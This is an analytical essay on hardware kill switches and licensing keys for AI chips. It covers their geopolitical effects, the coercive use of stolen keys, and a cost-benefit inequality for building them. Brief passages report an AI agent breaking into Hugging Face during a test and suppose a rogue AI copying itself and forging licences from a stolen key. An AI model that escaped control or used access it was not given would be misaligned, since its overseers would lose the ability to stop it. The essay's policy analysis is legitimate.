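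A state with authority over a hub also needs suitable laws and agencies to exploit it. Farrell and Newman examine SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, and the internet. The United States and its allies could make SWIFT hand over information and exclude foreign banks. On the internet, Washington collected vast amounts of data through American companies but had no institution that could make them cut another country off.

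A licensing service would be a hub that governments had built deliberately. Licences in Petrie's 2025 design run down with use, so renewal requests would show roughly how heavily each owner was using its chips. The licensing authority could also cut an owner off by refusing to renew. Whether it would do so in a trade dispute might depend on which agency held the key. A safety agency with a narrow mandate to stop dangerous training runs would be able to refuse renewal but would have no legal authority to do so in a trade dispute. Export-control officials already refuse sales on foreign-policy grounds, so withholding a licence would be a small step for them.

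Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The bill would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman applies Farrell and Newman's theory to proposals for tracking and disabling chips. He thinks these proposals would transfer enormous power to the United States, which in wartime could plausibly order manufacturers to switch chips off. That power would rest on American companies' dominance of AI chip design, which Washington has used before. In August 2020 it threatened to cut off companies in Taiwan and South Korea from American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei, which seriously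 disrupted Huawei's chip supply.

That measure affected chips Huawei had yet to receive, whereas withholding licences would stop chips that a customer had already paid for and installed. The holder could restart them as soon as the owner complied. Everyone would know that the holder had the key, so it wouldn't have to prove that, but it would have to convince the target that giving in would end the pressure. That would be hard if the holder could use the same key to back a new demand the following month.

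The target may also retaliate. When Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT over Ukraine, the head of the Russian bank VTB said exclusion would mean "the countries are on the verge of war", as Farrell and Newman recount. China has a chokepoint in critical minerals, so a government that withheld licences from Chinese chips might soon run short of materials for making its own. On 24 November 2026, a week after objecting to new US chip curbs, Beijing nonetheless extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient but had "many options".

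### The thief's credibility problem

A stolen licensing key is usually a poor tool for blackmail because it only lets the thief run chips. A blackmailer needs a disablement key, or the only surviving copy of a licensing key.

A state that has copied a disablement key might threaten to use it unless its rival lifts sanctions within a week. Anyone could claim to have the key, so the rival has little reason to believe the threat. But the thief can easily prove it has the key, without harming a chip, by signing a random message that the rival picks and can check with the public key. The rival then knows for certain that the key is compromised and can start replacing it, and owners can disconnect their chips from the channel that would carry the order to disable them.

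Let b be the probability that the rival assigns to an unproven claim, and L its loss if every chip stopped. Assume that the thief would carry out the threat, and that the rival won't begin an expensive replacement without proof. An unproven threat then carries an expected loss of b × L. If replacing the key on every chip takes R days at a steady pace, and the deadline comes d days after the proof, the proven threat carries a loss of

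(1 − d/R) × L

so proof strengthens the thief's hand only if 1 − d/R is greater than b.

| Time needed to replace the key | Chips still exposed after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 93% | 50% | 0% |
| 90 days | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| Replacement impossible | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a thief sets a seven-day deadline and the defender sees a 20% chance that an unproven claim to hold the key is true, the thief does better to withhold proof when replacing the key takes two days, but to provide it when replacement takes 14. Proving the claim therefore weakens the threat only if the defender can replace the key before the deadline. A thief could set a deadline of only a few hours, but few governments can lift sanctions or withdraw troops that fast, so short deadlines suit simple demands, such as keeping a fleet in port.

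The thief also has little to offer in return for concessions, because it can't convince a government that it has kept no copy of the key. A government that gave in would replace the key anyway, so its concessions would gain it only the time the replacement took.

#### When the threat could still work

The thief could show a willingness to act by switching off one data centre instead of only signing a message. This might also hide how the thief got the order signed, because the signature would be valid whether the thief had copied the key, bribed an employee or broken into the signing server. The defender might then fix the wrong weakness. Microsoft never found out how hackers had obtained its signing key. But a shutdown is an attack, and the victim might retaliate instead of negotiating.

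If the key's public half is wired into the chips, a thief can prove he has the key and lose little by doing so. Owners could still disconnect the chips from the network, which might be tolerable for a training run inside one building but would not work for chips that serve customers over one. A thief with the only surviving copy of a licensing key could do better, because he could sell licences one week at a time, much as a lawful holder could, until the owners had bought new chips.

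There is also no time for repairs on the eve of a war, whatever the design. But a state that expects to fight would probably rather use the key than threaten to, since even a few hours' warning would let owners disconnect their chips. A threat makes more sense when the aim is to keep another country out of a war. China, for example, might want to deter the United States from defending Taiwan. The Chinese officials who privately linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan may have been trying something similar. They revealed little by hinting at the intrusions, because Washington had already exposed them, and the hackers had entered so many networks that removing them all would be slow. But if a state hinted that it held one stolen key, the defender would know exactly what to replace.

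Even a false claim to have copied the key might push the authority into a costly replacement or frighten its customers, because the authority can't prove that nobody has copied it.

### China and the H20

The Chinese government's dispute with Nvidia began partly over proposals in Washington, without any public evidence that the company's chips had a remote shutdown switch. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, it gave two reasons for suspecting the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market and already on sale. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and, it claimed, American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was already mature, TRT World reports.

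The same evening, before Reber's blog post, Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which quotes the reply, notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty.

In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US Commerce Department turned this into a rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, but gave Washington no way to turn the chips off.

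Beijing then became the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first approved deliveries. Each buyer had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

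By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Eastland reports that by early December Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

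Fear of a kill switch is at most part of the explanation. Reuters attributes the delays to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, and China had good reasons for that reluctance before the H20 became an issue. Farrell and Newman trace its drive for domestic chips partly to 2018, when the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. A ban on future sales was enough to start that drive. Protecting Huawei from competition and bargaining over trade would be other motives. The summons gave officials a security argument for a policy they already had reasons to want.

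Chinese companies don't seem to share the state's fear of American control over the chips, or they buy them anyway. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow. The state is presumably more worried because it has to plan for a war, while the companies need chips to serve customers in the near term.

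### A fighter jet and a chipmaking machine

American allies had a similar scare in 2025, when rumours spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, a fighter flown by many Western air forces. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that a kill switch existed, and Kellerman agrees. But he quotes a former US defence official, interviewed by Farrell and Newman, who said the aircraft depends on maintenance, software updates and targeting intelligence that all come through the United States. Washington could block any of these, and the aircraft would then become less useful over weeks or months. A chip with a long licence would similarly keep running for a while after its last renewal.

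Spain, Portugal and Switzerland walked back or reconsidered purchases of the F-35, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper lists American control through embedded software among their reasons, alongside rising costs and a wish for autonomy. As with China, suspicion of such control strengthened doubts the buyers already had. Denials that the jet had a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because the buyers did depend on the United States.

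In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC could disable ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that ASML could do so remotely. ASML did not suffer a comparable loss of customers. It is the only maker of these machines, which cost up to $380 million each, so TSMC cannot switch suppliers. The reported purpose also suits the Taiwanese, since disabling the machines would keep an invader from using them. The remote switch would still be a target in peacetime, because an intruder who gained control of it could threaten the production of almost every leading AI chip.

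### When buyers leave

Even a small suspicion that a chip will be shut down can lead a buyer to choose a rival. Suppose two chips cost the same, but the one with a lock is worth 100 to its buyer and a weaker rival without one is worth 60. If a shutdown would only waste the locked chip, the buyer should choose the rival when the chance of a shutdown is above 40%. If a shutdown would also do 300 of damage, for instance by halting a bank or an air-defence system, the threshold falls to 10%. If the rival then improves until it is worth 90, the threshold falls to 2.5%. The buyers with the most to lose therefore switch first, and more follow as the alternatives improve.

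Most foreign buyers of Nvidia's chips can't switch suppliers for now, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace them. Their governments can still start building an alternative. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear being targeted to do this, and they see allies as the most serious threat to American control of a network, because allies are better able than China or Russia to set up a replacement. CSIS names companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel that could benefit from looking more neutral, though none of those countries has an AI chipmaker on Nvidia's scale.

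When buyers leave, the key controls fewer chips, but some attackers will want it just as much. In the earlier illustration, only exported American chips have the lock, and the key covers 23% of the world's AI computing power, with 5% in China and 18% in other countries. If China replaced all its locked chips with its own, the key would still cover 18%. The United States would lose its leverage over China's data centres, while China could attack the key without stopping any chips at home. For a rival that has replaced its locked chips, the key becomes a less valuable target only when the holder's allies leave too, or when the holder exempts its own chips.

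### Could a limited mechanism increase exports?

Some supporters of chip security expect the opposite effect on trade. If American officials could check that chips had stayed where they belonged, they might approve sales they would otherwise refuse. CSIS is wary of mandatory mechanisms but recommends a voluntary version, in which companies that verify their use of the chips would get them under simpler conditions. Location checks would be cheap, at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of servers. Security specialists cited by TRT World say such checks needn't compromise the chip or the customer's secrets.

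Customers would have to believe that the mechanism did nothing else, and the manufacturer's word might not be enough. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements. The industry's trade association had publicly called those requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account, and Infobae reports that he admitted the representatives put nothing in writing. A foreign buyer who read his account might still wonder what else the company could do. Letting outside engineers inspect the software would be more convincing than another denial.

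A lock is harder to justify on these grounds. It would reassure American officials more than location checks would, because they could disable a diverted chip, but the buyer would then be right to worry that its chips could be switched off. The H200 sales offer no support for a lock either way, because the chips had none when Washington approved the sales and Beijing obstructed them.

Nvidia's new rule for foreign cloud companies could provide some evidence on verification. If the companies that must install its monitoring tool buy more from other chipmakers over the next two years than similar companies that don't have to, suspicion is probably reducing Nvidia's sales. If Commerce approves larger orders for monitored companies, and they take the chips, that would give some support to the supporters' view. Buyers may accept almost any terms while chips are this scarce, so the comparison will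 mean more once supply catches up. Neither result would show how buyers feel about a lock. To learn that, the United States would have to offer the same customers a choice between its best chips with a lock and weaker ones without, and see which they ordered.

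## Does the danger outweigh the safety value?

Nvidia can estimate the sales it would lose to buyers who distrust a lock. The larger costs and benefits of a governance key are small changes in the probability of rare disasters, which are much harder to estimate. Analysts can still work out how big those changes would have to be for a key to be worth having.

### The break-even condition

Let s be the amount by which a key lowers the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, and H the harm such a catastrophe would do. Let c be the yearly probability that somebody compromises the key, by theft or denial, and uses that success to do damage D. Let w be the amount by which the key raises the yearly probability of a great-power war, and W the harm from that war. The key is worth having if

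s × H > c × D + w × W

Suppose that the catastrophe and the war would each do 100 units of harm, that a compromise of the key would do 5, and that the chance of a compromise is 1% a year. Then s must exceed w by 0.05 percentage points. If a compromise would instead do 50 units of harm, perhaps because it made a country lose a war it would otherwise have won, s must exceed w by 0.5 points.

In the first case, the expected harm from a compromise is no more than that of one extra great-power war every 2,000 years. If the key raised the yearly risk of war from 1% to 1.2%, that increase would do four times as much expected harm as theft and sabotage. The effect on the risk of war can therefore matter more than the direct damage when the two catastrophes are of similar size. With D at 50, the direct damage would be the greater harm.

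Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would mean human extinction should set H well above W, which makes the condition much easier to meet:

| Harm from AI catastrophe (H) | Harm from war (W) | Damage from a compromise (D) | s must exceed, if c is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | w + 0.05 points |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | w + 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | w/10 + 0.005 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | w/10 + 0.05 points |

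Using a single value for D ignores that losing the key could do far more damage in war than in peace. Suppose a great-power war has a 1% chance of starting each year anyway, and the enemy would then have a 50% chance of disabling the key, which would do 50 units of damage. That risk alone adds 0.25 points to the s required, five times as much as a 1% yearly chance of a peacetime compromise that does 5 units of damage.

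The key might also make war less likely, in which case w is negative. Aarne and Petrie worry that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may use force while it still has the advantage. A mutual veto might reassure such a state. If that reassurance cut the yearly risk of war by 0.1 percentage points, the key would pass the first test even if it prevented no AI catastrophes.

### The argument over an emergency halt

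A key can prevent a catastrophe only if halting AI would prevent it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that governments should build the ability to halt dangerous AI before they need it. They fear that people could lose control of AI systems or use them to make bioweapons, that a race could lead to war, and that a small group could gain extreme power. If AI begins to automate its own development, there may be little time to prepare. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this ability to halt AI an "Off Switch". It would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. It would require laws and institutions as well as technology.

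A halt doesn't require a governance key. Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which rival states could easily verify because the factories are few, large and fragile. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. In July 2025 they cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years, so the time to start early enough may be running out.

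Critics doubt that governments would use an emergency power well. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their AI systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that such a law was "very unlikely" to help the government stop a cyber intrusion immediately and "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and stop competing to do better.

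Misuse by the lawful holder belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality. If the holder had a 5% chance each year of wrongly shutting down chips, and each wrongful shutdown caused a loss of 2 units, s would have to be 0.1 points higher, twice what theft and sabotage add in the first example. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would delay some of AI's benefits and greatly expand governments' authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require even more intrusive measures and might be impossible.

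In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. Resilience should make many kinds of attack less damaging. A global licensing key would reduce that resilience, because every data centre would depend on the same signing service.

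The main disagreement is about whether a government would recognise the danger in time and stop the right systems. No historical case settles this, because no government has halted AI development worldwide.

### What a key adds to ordinary powers

Governments can already stop many chips, so s should count only the catastrophes that their other powers would fail to prevent.

The most obvious way to stop an AI system is to cut its power, and Texas has a version of this. A 2025 law lets the state's grid operator disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The power is nicknamed the "kill switch", but it is meant to protect the electricity supply and may not stop the chips. The law firm McGuireWoods explains that the operator can tell large users with backup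 generators to run on them. To stop an AI system, officials would also have to get the generators turned off, probably by sending someone to the site.

Cutting power to data centres is inconvenient but feasible. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down AI is relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level, but say that enforcement built into the chips does not have even working prototypes. A power cut works at once, whereas a regulator relying on seven-day licences would wait three and a half days on average for a user's chips to stop.

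A government can also order the chips' owners to act. Ansari rates access control by cloud companies as ready to use now, since they already suspend accounts and limit customers' access to chips. The US government could reach most of the world's AI computing power by issuing orders to five American companies. But customers can move to providers in other countries, and companies that run their own chips don't need a cloud provider.

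The AI Kill Switch Act would work through orders of this kind. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to keep the ability to disable their own systems, but the department would not get access to their servers or a universal switch. The department could begin by ordering a company to reduce a system's computing power or disable one capability. A foreign agency might forge such an order, but the company could telephone the department to check it. A chip would accept any order with a valid signature.

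The bill was still in committee on 26 November, and it has large gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar one. Congress could close those gaps by changing the bill's definitions, without putting a lock in any chip.

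How quickly officials could stop a dangerous system might also depend more on when they learned of it than on the switch. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident. If officials learned of the system only from that report, it would matter little whether its chips stopped six hours or three days after they decided to act.

A licensing key has a clear advantage when nobody knows which chips a dangerous system is using. Barnett and colleagues warn that finding a rogue AI that has copied itself widely could be effectively impossible. The authority could stop renewing licences altogether, or renew only those of data centres it had inspected, and the AI would lose every chip whose licence lapsed without anyone having to find it. This would also stop a great deal of harmless work, and it would fail if the AI could run on personal computers, which most proposals exempt. *Evaluating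 Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

The emergency might also make the key less reliable. An AI system that could spread through well-defended networks might be able to attack the signing service too. It would have little reason to destroy a licensing key that its own chips needed, but with a stolen copy it could license those chips itself.

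Smuggled chips are a better reason for a key, because their owners have already evaded the authorities. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. A shipment of 10,000 would be enough for the kind of secret project Petrie most wants to stop.

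The key also adds a lot for chips that a foreign government openly refuses to control. But stopping those chips would mean disabling computing on another state's territory against its will, which is the use most likely to start a war. A key can raise s without raising w much when the chips are smuggled, but it is likely to raise both when they are in a rival's own data centres.

### How large could s be?

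No one has measured s or w. Even a century of records would not be enough to distinguish a 1% yearly risk of war from 1.05%, and the world would have changed too much in that time for the comparison to be meaningful. Estimates of the components of s and w can still rule out some claims.

The 2023 survey of researchers gave a 5% risk of an extinction-level outcome, which is about 0.2% a year if spread evenly over 25 years. If a halt could prevent half of these catastrophes, and a tenth of those cases would require a key for the halt to work, then s is 0.01 points. That fails the first test even if the key has no effect on the risk of war. It passes if extinction counts for 1,000 and w is below 0.05 points.

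A more pessimistic forecaster might put the yearly risk at 1% and estimate that a fifth of the preventable cases could be prevented only with a key. Then s is 0.1 points, and the key passes the first test if w is below 0.05 points. If D is 50 and H is only 100, the key fails in both examples. People who agree completely about the key's security can still disagree about whether to build it, because they disagree about the danger from AI.

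The value of s would also change over time. Ansari cites an estimate that locks built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie's firmware version could arrive within about a year, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates its resistance to tampering as low.

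By the 2030s, a key might give its holder less control over who can develop advanced AI. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the most advanced ones, but if the methods keep improving, a developer could assemble enough old or Chinese-made chips to train an advanced model without needing a licence.

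### Five designs compared

The table assumes that short licences last 12 hours, that long licences last 90 days, and that three of five custodians must sign the long ones. The key for exported chips issues seven-day licences.

| Design | Speed of control | Harm if stolen | Harm if denied | Effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global disablement key | Minutes, for chips that receive the order | Very high: the thief can stop chips worldwide | Low: chips keep running | A thief can strike without warning |
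| Short licences | 6 hours on average | Moderate: the thief can run chips without permission | Very high: every chip stops within 12 hours | An attacker can wait until the day before a war, leaving little time for repairs |
| Long licences under a quorum | 45 days on average | Moderate, but theft is harder | Low at first: under a quarter of chips stop within three weeks | An attacker must act months ahead to stop every chip, leaving time for repairs |
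| Key for exported chips only | 3.5 days on average | Moderate: the thief can run smuggled chips | High for importers, low for the exporter | The exporter keeps its computing power while its allies may lose theirs |
| Verification alone | As fast as governments can act, perhaps never abroad | Low to moderate: the thief can forge evidence | Low: chips keep running unobserved | False evidence may cause alarm, but nobody can stop chips through the system |

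The global disablement key is the hardest to justify. A smuggler can block its signal, so it mainly controls connected chips in known data centres, most of which governments can stop by other means. Its safety benefit is therefore small, yet it is the most dangerous key to lose.

Short licences would help in an emergency only if officials noticed the danger and agreed what to do within hours. Such licences would also keep the armed forces and hospitals permanently half a day from a shutdown. Long licences are too slow for most emergencies, but they could deter smuggling almost as well as short ones, because few buyers would pay a smuggler's price for chips that stopped working within 90 days. They would also be far less dangerous in a war, although a blackout could remove much of that advantage.

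Verification alone prevents fewer catastrophes than a key that works as intended, since it can't shut down a missing chip. But it also does the least direct damage if compromised. Governments that already had verification would need to ask how many more catastrophes a key would prevent, and many proposals for a key would look weaker by that measure.

### Who bears the risk of a key for exports

American politicians find it natural to control only exported chips. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, wants a tag on every chip that leaves the United States, Eastland reports. Limiting location tags to exports does little harm, because a tag can't stop a chip from working. But if only exported chips had locks, chips abroad would face far more of the danger than chips in the United States.

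An attack on the lock's licensing key would stop allies' data centres but not American ones. If the lock prevented an AI catastrophe, however, everyone would benefit, including Americans.

The inequality can therefore hold for the exporter and fail for its allies. Suppose that, for both the exporter and an ally, H and W are 100, s is 0.2 points, w is 0.1 points and c is 1%. If losing the key would do the exporter only 5 units of damage, through angry customers and lost sales, the exporter gains from the lock because s is above the 0.15 points it needs. If the loss would do the ally 50 units of damage, the ally is worse off because it needs s to exceed 0.6 points. The exporter also has too little reason to pay for backup signing centres, because most of the damage from a failure would fall on others.

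If China disabled the governance key before a war over Taiwan, it might deprive Japan of much of its AI without stopping any chips in America. Japan would not know whether Washington would treat this as seriously as an attack on American data centres.

Aarne and Petrie mention a variant that would reduce this problem. Each chip would need a licence from the government of the country where its owner is supposed to use it. Japan would license the chips in Japan, so the loss of an American key would not stop them, and Japan could refuse to license any that smugglers had taken elsewhere. However, the United States would have to trust the governments of transit countries such as Malaysia to guard their keys and refuse licences for missing chips. Otherwise, it would have to keep the power to stop chips in those countries, which would leave them exposed to an attack on the American key.
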